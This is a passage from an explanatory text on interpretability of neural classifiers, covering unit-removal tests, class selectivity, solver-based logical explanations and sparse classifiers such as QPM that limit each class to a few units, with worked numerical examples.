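2. Write down which classes should lose accuracy without the top units, and roughly how much.
3. On a second set of inputs, set the activations of those units to zero or to their averages.
4. For every class, measure the change in accuracy and in the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, in logits.
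5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with many random sets of the same number of units, drawn from the same layer and about as active as the linked ones.

Suppose that removing five linked units lowers accuracy on "bedroom" by 20 points, and that only 3 of 200 random sets of five units lower it by at least as much when removed. Counting the linked set, 4 of 201 sets, or about 2%, cause a loss this large, so removing five random units is unlikely to do so.

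The random units need to match the tested unit in activity and layer, because any unit looks important when compared with units whose removal has little effect. Unit 4 in the four-unit network is inactive on the photograph of the dog, so setting it to zero does nothing, and any active unit seems to matter more. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found in three networks that removing units from early layers did more damage than removing units from later ones.

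The test can fail because step 2 puts the prediction in writing. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, consider a prediction weak if it says only that selective units exist. They prefer one such as that removing a unit that responds to curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and that the loss should be larger the more selectively the unit responds to curves. They also want a competing prediction. If the network represents curves across many units, removing that combination should lower accuracy more than removing any single unit.

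### The four-unit network with a unit missing

Setting each unit to zero in turn gives these logits for the photograph of the dog:

| Unit removed | Husky | Wolf | Truck | Husky's lead over wolf | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.4 | −1.15 | 0.1 | husky |
| Unit 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.15 | −0.5 | wolf |
| Unit 2 | 2.7 | 2.1 | −1.2 | 0.6 | husky |
| Unit 3 | 2.2 | 2.1 | −0.95 | 0.1 | husky |
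| Unit 4 | 2.5 | 2.4 | −1.15 | 0.1 | husky |

Only removing unit 1 changes the answer. Removing unit 2 widens husky's lead from 0.1 to 0.6 and raises its probability from 0.52 to 0.64, so unit 2 was reducing husky's lead. Measuring accuracy would not reveal this, because the answer is husky either way. Removing unit 3 lowers the husky and wolf logits by 0.3 each, leaving the lead unchanged, which is why step 4 measures the lead and not the husky logit alone.

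In the last hidden layer, removing a unit just subtracts its contributions, so we could have filled in the table without running the network. We learn more from the experiment when we count errors over many images or remove units from earlier layers.

Setting a unit to its average instead of zero can give a different result. If unit 1's average activation is 1.5, the logits become 1.9 for husky and 1.95 for wolf, so wolf wins by only 0.05 instead of 0.5. If unit 4's average is 0.5, setting it to that value turns it on, and husky's lead grows to 0.6. As with Shapley values, only the difference between a unit's activation and its average counts, so unit 4 has an effect even though it is silent.

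### The class selectivity index

A quicker way to guess which units matter to a class is to look for units that respond mainly to that class. Morcos and colleagues measure this with the class selectivity index:

selectivity = (highest class mean − mean of the others) / (highest class mean + mean of the others)

If a unit's activation averages 4 on huskies and 1 on all other classes, the index is (4 − 1) / (4 + 1), or 0.6. The index is 0 for a unit with the same average activation on every class and 1 for a unit that is active on only one class.

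With many classes, a unit can have a high index even if it responds to several of them. Suppose a unit averages 4 on ten of 1,000 classes and 0 on the rest. Leaving out one of the ten, its mean over the other 999 classes is 36/999, or about 0.036, so the index is 0.98. A unit that carries a little information about every class gets a low index, as Morcos and colleagues acknowledge. The index also ignores the unit's output weights, so it can't show whether the unit affects any class.

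### Do selective units matter?

Morcos and colleagues set units in image classifiers to zero one at a time and measured how much the loss, a measure of error, rose on test images. They then compared this rise with each unit's selectivity. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, which is close to no relation. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network.

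The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and later layers showed no relation. Pooling the layers would also make the correlation more negative, because units in early layers are less selective and removing them does more damage.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment but measured the damage class by class. Removing any one unit from their scene-classifying AlexNet lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. But for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. Removing the bed unit lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 points, a loss that by itself lowers the average over all 365 classes by only 0.06 points. They confirmed that removing selective units did less damage to overall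 accuracy, but found that it did more damage to the worst-affected class.

Measuring only the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, since some class will do badly by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each a fixed mixture of all the units in the layer, and again measured the damage to the worst-hit class. Removing single units still did more damage in both AlexNet and a ResNet-18.

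Selectivity is only a rough guide to which class removing a unit will harm most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of the network to predict the most harmed class from a unit's selectivity for each class. It was right for 38% of the units in two other copies. That is far better than guessing among 365 classes, but not accurate enough for selectivity to replace the removal test.

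Both experiments removed units from a finished network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out that such a test can't show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place, because the other units learned to work alongside them. They trained new networks with an extra term in the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the penalty cut mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Cutting selectivity to 0.12 returned accuracy to about its original level, and stronger penalties lowered it further. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of about 20. Rewarding selectivity did much more harm.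 Accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell even with the smallest reward and was about 25% at α = 5.

Selectivity might have shifted from single units to combinations of units, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations. They found that this maximum selectivity had also fallen, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed about the same whatever the penalty. That exception makes sense because a classifier has to separate the classes somewhere before its output.

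Networks learn selective units, which is puzzling if they can do without them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity in ResNet-50s over 90 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. It then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle layers, but stayed high in the last group of layers.

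Ranadive and colleagues penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different times. A strong penalty from the start lowered the network's accuracy throughout training, but the same penalty made little difference if it began after the first epoch. One possible reason is that the network is still almost linear during the first epoch, so later layers can pass on crude class information from earlier ones. They also found that early and late layers were unusually similar then, which fits this account but doesn't prove it. Rewarding extra selectivity early on didn't improve learning.

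They also removed units from the fully trained networks, starting with the most selective. This did less damage than removing units in random order in the early and middle layers, but more in the last group of layers. So selectivity is a better sign of importance near the output, where Morcos and colleagues had found no relation between the two when they removed units one at a time.

These findings are compatible because they concern different things. Suppose a trained network recognises youth hostels mainly by a unit that responds to beds. Removing the unit would ruin the network's accuracy on that class but barely change its average accuracy over all classes. Another network, trained with a penalty on selectivity, might recognise youth hostels just as well by using many less selective units. The first network may still have needed selective units during its first epoch. The drop in accuracy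 on a class when a unit is removed is the relevant evidence for a link between the two in a particular network. The training experiments are a reason not to conclude that every good scene classifier needs a bed unit.

The sizes of the losses may not carry over to other networks either. Zhou and colleagues found that adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, reduced the accuracy lost on the worst-hit class when a single unit was removed. So did dropout, which switches off random units at each training step. The 50-point loss on "waterfall" came from a network that had no batch normalisation and no dropout in its convolutional layers.

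### Removing units from an audio model

Researchers have since studied class-specific units in newer kinds of model. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026) examines an audio transformer with 12 layers of 3,072 units each. The model learned by predicting hidden parts of unlabelled recordings, and a linear classifier on top assigns the classes.

For each unit, Kawamura and colleagues calculated how often clips of each class activated it. They rescaled these frequencies to add up to 1 and computed their entropy, which is low when a few classes account for most of the total. With four classes, the entropy ranges from 0 for a unit that is active on only one class to 1.39 for a unit that is equally active on all four. For most of the collections, they kept the 1% of units with the lowest entropy, then selected those that were active most often on a given class. Keeping a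 fixed percentage always selects some units, even if none is very specific, so the selection alone is weak evidence of a link.

In recordings of actors expressing emotions, 22 units were specific to both anger and happiness. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on those two emotions and changed it little on the others. Removing 22 random units had smaller effects, spread across the emotions. In music, 26 units were specific to both classical and jazz. Kawamura and colleagues report that removing these units did not lower accuracy on either genre but raised it on country and pop. Removing 26 random units made no difference.

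The emotion result supports the link to anger and happiness. The music result shows that the units affect the classifier, but not that classical or jazz depends on them. The classifier had been right on every classical and jazz clip, and a class can lose much of its lead before any clip changes category. Measuring the logits might therefore have revealed a loss that accuracy missed. The remaining units specific to each genre, about 70 per genre in all, may also have been enough to recognise it.

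The random units matched the specific ones in number but not in layer or activation. Kawamura and colleagues had selected the specific units partly for being active on many clips of the class, so a random set probably included more units that were inactive on those clips, which made the random removals an easy comparison.

### How a removal test can mislead

**Redundancy.** If two units duplicate each other, removing just one changes nothing, as in the OR network. Some training methods, such as dropout, encourage duplicates. Morcos and colleagues trained digit classifiers with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. These networks lost little accuracy on their training images until the share of units removed exceeded their dropout rate.

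Removing units in groups can expose duplicates. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever unit most reduced accuracy on a class. Accuracy on the class fell by an average of 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, whereas random removals made almost no difference. Redundancy may also hide the importance of selective units. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Amjad and colleagues found in 2018 that such units looked unimportant when removed one at a time but useful when removed in groups. Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because when Ranadive and colleagues removed units in groups, the selective ones in the early and middle layers still mattered less than random ones.

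**Compensation by other units.** Removing a unit can switch on another that it had been suppressing. Suppose unit A has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1 to the husky logit, so it adds 2 to that logit. A later unit, B, computes ReLU(1.5 − A) and has the same weight to the husky logit. With A at 2, B is off. Removing A raises B's activation to 1.5, so the husky logit falls by only 0.5.

If we hold B at zero while removing A, the logit falls by 2. The 0.5 drop is the right figure for predicting what the altered network will do, while the drop of 2 measures how much A was supplying directly. Reporting only the 0.5 would make A look minor. Retraining the network after a removal allows even more compensation, since every other unit can then adjust to make up for the loss.

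**Activations the network never produces.** Fixing a unit at an unusual value can reduce accuracy because later layers were not trained on that value. Morcos and colleagues found that in networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting units to their averages reduced accuracy more than setting them to zero, possibly because many ReLU units usually output zero. If a unit's activation is 0 on nine images out of ten and 10 on the other, its average is 1, a value it never takes.

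Setting a removed unit to zero isn't always safer than setting it to its average. If a unit's activation always lies between 4 and 6, zero is unusual for it and the average is normal. A third option is to copy the unit's activation from a randomly chosen image. This guarantees a value the unit really produces, but the value may still be unusual in combination with the other units' activations. If all three methods give similar losses, an unusual value is unlikely to be the cause.

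**Choosing and testing units on the same data.** Suppose we test 100 units on 200 images of a class. Removing any one unit changes the result on 8 images, and each change is equally likely to be for better or worse. On average, then, removing a unit has no effect on accuracy for the class. There is still about a 97% chance that removing at least one of the units will appear to reduce the number of correctly classified images by 6 or more, a loss of at least 3 percentage points. If we chose that unit and reported its loss on the same 200 images, we would be presenting a chance result as a real effect.

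Zhou and colleagues appear to have used the same validation images to choose which units to remove at each step and to measure the damage. This could exaggerate the damage compared with their random removals, which were chosen without regard to the damage they caused. Chance probably explains only part of the 28-point drop, but the loss on new images would be a better estimate. Ghorbani and Zou avoided this problem in their Shapley study by scoring units on one set of images and testing them on another.

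### Conditions that guarantee a class

A removal test covers only the inputs that someone tries. In the last hidden layer of the four-unit network, simple algebra covers every input. Writing a₁ to a₄ for the activations, the answer is husky exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- to beat wolf: 0.3a₁ + a₄ > a₂
- to beat truck: 1.7a₁ + 0.5a₃ > 0.5a₂ + 0.2a₄

If we set a₁ to zero, then for any photograph, husky can score higher than wolf only when unit 4 is more active than unit 2.

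It is harder to state such a condition in terms of the input, because each ReLU in between can be on or off. The heart model's 50 hidden units allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion, although many of them may be impossible. Labbaf and colleagues use a logical solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist. Their explanation of a class is a condition on the input that guarantees that class, so every input that meets the condition gets that class. They find one as follows:

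1. Write the whole network as formulas, along with the permitted range of each input.
2. Choose a real case, such as a patient whom the network puts at high risk, and state its exact input values.
3. Add the false claim that the network gives this case a different class, and have the solver prove the contradiction.
4. Extract from the proof a looser condition on the inputs that the real case meets and that still rules out any other class. This step is called Craig interpolation.

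The condition can relate several inputs, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Earlier logical methods gave each input its own interval, which can't express a trade-off between inputs.

With one version of the extraction step, average results for three models were as follows:

| Model | Inputs | Hidden units | Inequalities and equations per explanation | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
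| Heart attack risk | 13 | 50 | 51 | 0.04 |
| Obesity level | 15 | 40, in three layers | 46 | 0.34 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 200 | 209 | 10.25 |

The strictest of the other versions loosened none of the inputs, so it guaranteed the class only for the original case, which the network had already classified. The loosest needed about 67,000 inequalities and equations for each digit. Shortening explanations is also slow. For the heart model, a thorough search cut one version from 51 conditions to about 4, but the time rose from 0.04 to 17 seconds. A doctor could check 4 conditions but not 209. For each of the other two models, the same search did not finish the 50 test cases within two hours.

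Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the work by using the state of each hidden unit, on or off, at the chosen input. They can guide the solver to try that state first, which changes only the order of the search and doesn't affect the guarantee. They can also fix a unit in its current state, which removes one of the two cases but requires an extra condition to keep the unit in that state.

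Fixing a ReLU on or off can give a correct explanation that leaves out many inputs with the same answer, as the OR network shows. Suppose its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, can each be anything from 0 to 1, and the network answers "yes" when its score, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), is above 0.5. For the input (0.9, 0.8), the ReLU is off. If we fix it off, the score is always 1, so we only need the condition that keeps it off, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. This guarantees "yes" for half of all possible inputs, but the network answers "yes" whenever x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, which covers 87.5% of them. An explanation that uses separate intervals for x₁ and x₂ could cover at most about 56% of possible inputs.

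Kolárik and colleagues prove that this works for any network of the type they study. Wherever the extra conditions hold, the simplified network gives the same output as the original, so any guarantee for the simplified network also holds for the original. To avoid fixing too many units, they look for a slightly altered input that the network puts in a different class. They then fix only the hidden units that don't switch on or off between the two inputs, since those that do may help determine where the class changes.

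They report that guiding the solver made it faster by orders of magnitude, and that their approach can explain deep networks that earlier logical methods couldn't handle. Their tests include colour images with 3,072 input values, such as photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign. The explanations are still large and complex, so people need a further step, such as a visualisation, to understand them. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds its numbers, so an input very close to the boundary between two classes could get a different answer in practice.

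A guarantee of this kind doesn't show that the class depends on any particular unit. An explanation might require unit 1 to be on because the solver fixed it that way, even if the class would be the same with the unit off. To test the link directly, we could delete unit 1 from the formulas, keep the condition on the inputs, and have a solver search for an input that now gets a different class. If the solver proved that there is none, unit 1 would be unnecessary for that class throughout the region. If it found one, removing the unit would change the class for that input.

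## Building classifiers in which each class uses few units

The measures described so far are applied to a network that is already trained, and any short list of units leaves out most of the links between units and classes. Another approach is to change the classifier so that each class has only a few non-zero output weights. A short list can then include every unit that a class uses. Restricting the weights in this way can lower accuracy, and the remaining units may still be hard to interpret.

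### Refitting only the output layer

The cheapest change keeps every hidden layer and replaces only the output layer. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, recorded the last hidden layer's activations on the training data and fitted new output weights to them. The fit, called an elastic net, minimises

prediction error + λ × [α × Σ |weight| + ½(1 − α) × Σ weight²]

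where λ sets the strength of the penalty and α divides it between the two terms. The absolute-value term makes many weights exactly zero. The squared term spreads weight over units that rise and fall together, so near-duplicates tend to enter the layer as a group.

The absolute-value term is easiest to follow in linear regression with uncorrelated units on a common scale, where it moves every weight towards zero by the same amount and sets to zero any that would cross it. With a shift of 0.5, the husky weights of 1.2, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.8 become 0.7, 0, 0 and 0.3. This removes two links but also shrinks the other two, which is one way sparsity can reduce accuracy.

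Wong and colleagues started with λ so large that every weight was zero and lowered it in 100 steps, which gave a series of layers from empty to dense. They kept the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best. Training the whole series for ImageNet took about six hours on one graphics card.

An ImageNet layer that used about 20 units per class, instead of 2,048, was still accurate. The next table shows how two classifiers performed with all their units, with only the units that had the largest weights, and with only the others. The largest-weight group had ten units per class for ImageNet and five for film reviews, which were sorted as positive or negative.

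| Classifier | Output layer | All units | Top units only | Other units only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Film reviews, BERT | Dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Film reviews, BERT | Sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

In the dense review classifier, using only the five units with the largest weights gave accuracy little better than guessing, and removing them lowered accuracy by almost nothing. An explanation that listed only those five would be badly misleading. In the sparse version, the top five account for all of the accuracy, partly by construction, since a sparse layer uses few other units. Ranking units by contribution instead of weight might also have improved explanations of the dense layers.

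Fewer links also make errors easier to trace. Setting a single unit to zero corrected more than 30% of the sparse ImageNet classifier's mistakes.

### Can people predict what the sparse layer will do?

Wong and colleagues tested this with crowd workers on 100 ImageNet classes. In each task, workers saw five units that the output layer used for one class, without being told which class it was. Each unit came with its weight and a synthetic picture designed to activate it strongly. The workers then chose which of three photographs best matched the five units.

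The correct choice was the photograph to which the classifier gave the highest probability of the hidden class, whether or not it belonged to that class. One photograph came from the top 0.01% of test images by that probability, another from between the 98th and 99th percentiles, and the third from between the 90th and 95th. There were 1,000 tasks for each kind of layer. Five workers did each task, and their votes were weighted by their stated confidence.

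| Correct photograph | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| From the hidden class | 44.0% | 72.2% |
| From another class | 30.6% | 57.3% |

Guessing would give 33.3%. The last row matters most, because workers who simply recognised the object and looked for it would do badly there. The workers still predicted the sparse classifier's choice well above chance in that row.

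The study used a network trained to withstand altered inputs, because synthetic pictures for ordinary networks are often hard to interpret. Its sparse layer had an accuracy of 57.7% and used about 39 units per class, but workers saw only five of them, roughly an eighth. The study chose these five at random from the units with at least 5% of the largest weight. Five random units from a dense layer may contribute very little of the evidence, so the study doesn't show how well people would do with the five that contribute most.

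### Does a sparse layer explain the original classifier?

Refitting a layer produces a new classifier, and its explanations describe that classifier rather than the original. Wong and colleagues examined a language model trained to flag toxic comments without treating words for identity groups as evidence of toxicity. The sparse version treated such words as strong evidence *against* toxicity. When they added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse classifier had flagged, it classified 74.4% of them as non-toxic.

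The original classifier called 62.2% of the same altered comments non-toxic, so the bias found in the sparse layer seems to exist in the original too, where it was much harder to see from the output weights. The 62.2% may overstate the bias, because the original classifier might have missed some of those comments even without the extra word. Running it on the unaltered comments would show how many, and the same comparison is worth making for anything learned from a refitted layer.

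### Assigning units to classes during training

Refitting can only choose among the units that training produced. In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) changed the training so that units in the last convolutional layer specialise by class. They added a gate matrix with a row for each class, a column for each unit, and values between 0 and 1. Every column must contain at least one 1, so each unit belongs fully to some class. A penalty on the sum of the gates keeps most of the other gates near zero.

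Training alternates between two paths:

1. On the standard path, the network classifies an image in the usual way, and training adjusts the network's weights.
2. On the gated path, each unit's activation is multiplied by its gate for the image's correct class. A photograph of a plane must then be classified using mostly the units assigned to planes. Training adjusts both the weights and the gates.

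The small CIFAR-10 network trained through the gated path in one epoch out of three. Liang and colleagues alternated the paths because the gated path blocks most units, which makes its training signal too weak relative to the standard path's if both run together. The finished classifier uses only the standard path, since choosing the right gates requires already knowing the class.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.9%, compared with 91.7% after ordinary training. On ImageNet it was 67.8%, compared with 69.8%. Liang and colleagues call the results comparable, but the two-point drop on ImageNet is about as large as the drop from the sparse refit.

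The classes became more separate. When Liang and colleagues removed the units with a gate above 0.5 for "plane", the CIFAR-10 network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network could still recognise them after losing the 10% of its units most active on planes. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because high activation is a poor guide to which units a class depends on. The correlation between units for different classes was also about half as high as in the ordinary network.

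The gates have no effect once training ends, so a unit assigned to planes can still have a sizeable output weight to "ship". Anyone describing the finished classifier has to check the output weights as well as the gate matrix.

Loverich (2026), in *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks*, assigns every unit in every learned layer to a fixed class before training. For each class, a layer keeps only the most active units and sets the others to zero. A class's score is the sum, across layers, of the mean squared activation of its kept units, so there is no separate output layer.

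The network learns without backpropagation. If an image's correct class already outscores the others by a sufficient margin, training leaves the connections unchanged. Otherwise, it strengthens the connections into units of the correct class and weakens those into units of the highest-scoring wrong class. Each change depends on the activations at the two ends of the connection.

Average accuracy was about 98.2% on handwritten digits and 80.7% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 accuracy is well below the gated network's 91.9%, although the two designs differ in many other ways. Computing the score from only the first layer's activations gave 11.2% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. The activation of a first-layer unit assigned to "dog" is therefore almost no help in telling whether the picture shows a dog. The label describes how the unit was trained, and the unit also feeds later units of every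 other class.

Each class is also linked to many units. The CIFAR-10 network has 128 units per class in each of its three layers and keeps eight of them at each position. Because the assignments are fixed, we know where each class score comes from, but Loverich doesn't test whether fixed assignments make decisions easier to explain.

Another drawback of units that belong to one class is that they barely help explain the classifier's decisions. We learn only that it answered "plane" because its plane units were active. Explaining what distinguishes a plane from a ship requires units that several classes share.

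### Five shared units per class

*QPM* describes the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, a classifier that has fewer units than classes, so classes must share units. It usually has 50 units in the last hidden layer and uses five for each class. With 200 bird species, each unit is used for 20 species on average. There are more than two million ways to choose five units from 50, so every species can have its own combination.

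The method has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary dense classifier with an extra penalty that discourages strongly weighted units from responding to the same part of an image.
2. Measure how each unit's activation correlates with membership of each class over the training images.
3. Choose the 50 units and the links between units and classes together, by solving an optimisation problem.
4. Replace the output weights with 1 for each chosen link and 0 for every other, and remove the biases.
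5. Keep those weights fixed and fine-tune the rest of the network, so that the units adapt to the classes they now serve.

Step 3 finds the choice with the highest value of

Σ a(c, i) − Σ r(i, k) + Σ b(i)

The first sum covers the chosen links, and a(c, i) is the correlation between class c and unit i. The second sum covers pairs of chosen units, and r(i, k) is high if units i and k correlate with the same classes. This sum therefore discourages duplicates. The third sum gives a bonus to units that respond to a small part of the image. The problem is quadratic because its terms multiply two yes-or-no choices, such as whether to keep unit i and whether to keep unit k.

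The solution must contain exactly 50 units, each class must use exactly five, and no two classes may use the same five. Solving the problem exactly takes too long, so the method starts with looser constraints and tightens them wherever a solution breaks the original ones. This usually took less than four hours for datasets of birds or cars and about 11 hours for ImageNet.

### Two classes that differ in one unit

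Suppose such a classifier links husky and wolf to four shared units and each class to one unit of its own. A photograph of a husky might produce the activations below. We assume the units' names are correct.

| Unit | Activation | Link to husky | Link to wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright ears | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Long muzzle | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Thick fur | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Bushy tail | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Pale face markings | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
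| Long legs | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Logit | | 4.6 | 4.3 |

The shared units add 3.8 to both logits, so they cancel when we subtract one logit from the other. The husky logit is higher by 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.3. For every photograph, the choice between the two classes therefore depends only on whether the face markings unit is more active than the long legs unit. The shared units still affect comparisons with other classes, such as truck.

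The table also lets us predict a mistake. If snow covered the dog's face and the markings unit fell to zero, the husky score would drop to 3.8 and the classifier would choose wolf. *QPM* gives a real example. Its classifier distinguishes Rottweilers from Dobermans only by their heads, and it classified a Doberman as a Rottweiler when the head was out of view.

Such pairs are probably uncommon. Two classes that share four of their five units have a similarity of 0.8 on the scale that *QPM* uses. For the 25 pairs of bird species that people described most alike, the average similarity between classes was about half the similarity in the human descriptions, which suggests two or three shared units. In a sparse refit with five units per class, the average was only 2.5% of the human similarity. Such a refit can give two similar birds almost entirely different units, which makes them hard to compare.

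### What the short list costs

*QPM* reports the accuracy of several versions of ResNet-50. The SLDD-Model, an earlier method, selects 50 units with the elastic net and then fine-tunes the network.

| Method | Units per class | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense classifier | 2,048 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| Sparse refit only | 5 | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% |
| SLDD-Model | 5 | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% |
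| QPM | 5 | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |

Refitting works well with about 20 units per ImageNet class, but with five, accuracy falls by 18 points. The SLDD-Model recovers nearly 15 of those points by fine-tuning the units, and QPM adds another 1.5. QPM's quadratic program therefore improves accuracy less than fine-tuning does, but it also gives every class the same number of equally weighted links.

QPM still loses 1.9 points of accuracy on ImageNet. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on which classes lose accuracy, because a small average loss can include a large loss on one class.

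*DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) limits each class to a short list of units without losing accuracy compared with a standard way of using a large vision model. It leaves DINOv2 unchanged and trains a small network on top of it. This network converts DINOv2's description of each image patch into activation maps, which the classifier averages and sums as in QPM. Training took about 6 seconds per epoch, compared with 40 for a ResNet-50 QPM.

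| Classifier on DINOv2 | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Linear output layer on the whole-image description | 87.9% | 91.7% |
| Dense version of the same small network | 78.1% | 92.9% |
| DINO-QPM, 50 units and 5 per class | 88.3% | 94.0% |
| DINO-QPM, 40 units and 4 per class | 88.3% | 94.0% |

Few links alone don't explain the ten-point gain over the dense version on birds, because Zimmermann and colleagues also penalised scattered activation during fine-tuning, and stronger penalties raised accuracy considerably. They point out that the linear layer scored below the published DINOv2 result, which used a more elaborate set-up, so the advantage over the best dense classifier could be smaller or absent.

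Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird are a real case like the husky and wolf. In the classifier, the two classes share four of their five units. The unit specific to Brewer's blackbird is active at the beak, which birdwatchers also use to tell the two apart. Overall, 95% of the activation behind the predicted class fell on the bird, compared with 43% for the linear layer.

DINOv2 mixes information between patches, so a map centred on the beak doesn't prove that the beak caused the activation. The method may rely on that mixing. With the original DINO, whose patch descriptions have less in common with its description of the whole image, accuracy on birds was only 37.1%. Zimmermann and colleagues think this is partly because the patches contain too little information about the whole image. If so, a unit that is active at the beak may also depend on what surrounds it. Covering the beak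 and measuring the change in the unit's activation would test this.

### Several concepts in one unit

With 50 units for 1,000 ImageNet classes, each unit contributes to 100 classes on average. Probably not every such group of classes shares one concept that people could name. The units may therefore be polysemantic even if the output layer is easy to understand.

In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) found evidence, in every architecture they tested, that some units represent more than one concept. To create a clear case, they trained QPMs on a combined dataset of birds and cars, and some units were linked to both bird and car classes. A unit linked to the western gull and several cars is unlikely to represent one concept.

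Their remedy splits the units of a finished QPM without retraining it:

1. For each unit, collect the images that activate it and record which ReLUs inside the network are on or off.
2. Reduce each on-off pattern to a single number, chosen so that different groups of classes lie far apart.
3. Sort the numbers into clusters, letting a statistical criterion decide how many there are.
4. Treat each cluster as a separate concept, and link each class to the concept it shows instead of to the whole unit.

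This resembles how Bağcı and colleagues divide a polysemantic unit by the routes that activate it. On the combined dataset, the method separated birds from cars in every mixed unit without information about which classes were birds and which were cars. But birds and cars look very different, so this is an easier test than separating two concepts that both occur in birds.

For ordinary datasets, where the true concepts are unknown, Norrenbrock and colleagues measured whether the split made predictions more precise. They used conformal prediction, which returns a set of classes guaranteed to contain the correct one at a chosen average rate. One version adds classes to the set from most to least probable until their total probability passes a threshold. A unit that is active for the wrong concept raises the logits of many unlikely classes, which makes the set larger. On ImageNet, splitting the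 units reduced the average set to 66% of its previous size with the same 88% guarantee.

The smaller sets are good evidence that the units had been mixing things the classifier needed to keep apart, but they don't show that a person could name each concept. To test that more directly, Norrenbrock and colleagues compared image patches using another vision model, DINOv3, and found that the patches activating one concept were more alike than those activating a whole unit. However, a model measured the similarity, not a person.

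Splitting units also improves accuracy in other networks. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained a network with eight hidden units on a logic task with 32 yes-or-no inputs in eight groups of four. The answer was "yes" if all four inputs in at least one group were on. They then replaced each unit with two, divided its incoming connections between them, and removed enough small weights to keep the total number of weights unchanged.

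Test accuracy was 78.7% for the original network, 88.7% with a random division, and 99.4% when each group's inputs stayed together. Both divisions probably helped because fewer groups have to share a unit. In a simplified theory, doubling the number of units in this way reduces the expected number of overlaps between groups by a factor of about 2⁷, or 128. The benefit was smaller when the network already had plenty of units.

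Kong and colleagues also found gains in image classifiers, so fewer connections per unit need not reduce accuracy. But their method gives each class more units to draw on, not a short list. Adding units to a classifier can make each unit's meaning clearer, because fewer concepts have to share it, but it also makes explanations longer. MonoQPM compromises by keeping each class's list short while drawing it from a larger collection of concepts.

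### When fine-tuning changes what a unit means

In QPM, the links between units and classes stay fixed during fine-tuning, but what a unit responds to can change. For example, a unit may respond to dark wings when the quadratic program assigns it to 20 species, and to dark heads by the end of training. A name given to the unit before fine-tuning may then be wrong.

This change is intentional. The program can only choose units that already correlate with the classes, and fine-tuning is meant to make each one represent something its classes share. The units seem to change considerably. *QPM* measures how clearly a unit's activations divide into a low and a high group. For birds, the average rose from 74% in the dense network to 96% in the QPM, though some of the increase could come from selecting 50 units out of 2,048.

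The units should be named after fine-tuning, and any earlier names discarded. It also helps to run the same images through the network before and after fine-tuning and correlate each unit's two sets of activations. A low correlation would show that the unit has changed and that the correlations used to choose its links no longer describe it.

Fixed links guarantee that the five listed units determine the class score, but not that those units are named correctly. A false name is arguably more harmful in a QPM than in a dense network, because each unit accounts for a fifth of the class's links and people have good reason to trust the rest of the explanation.

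### Whether to refit, retrain or leave the network alone

To explain decisions that a classifier has already made, it is best to analyze that classifier rather than replace it with a sparse one. The replacement may reach the same decision for different reasons, and a patient refused treatment needs to know the reasons for the original decision. The contributions and removal tests described earlier apply directly to the original network.

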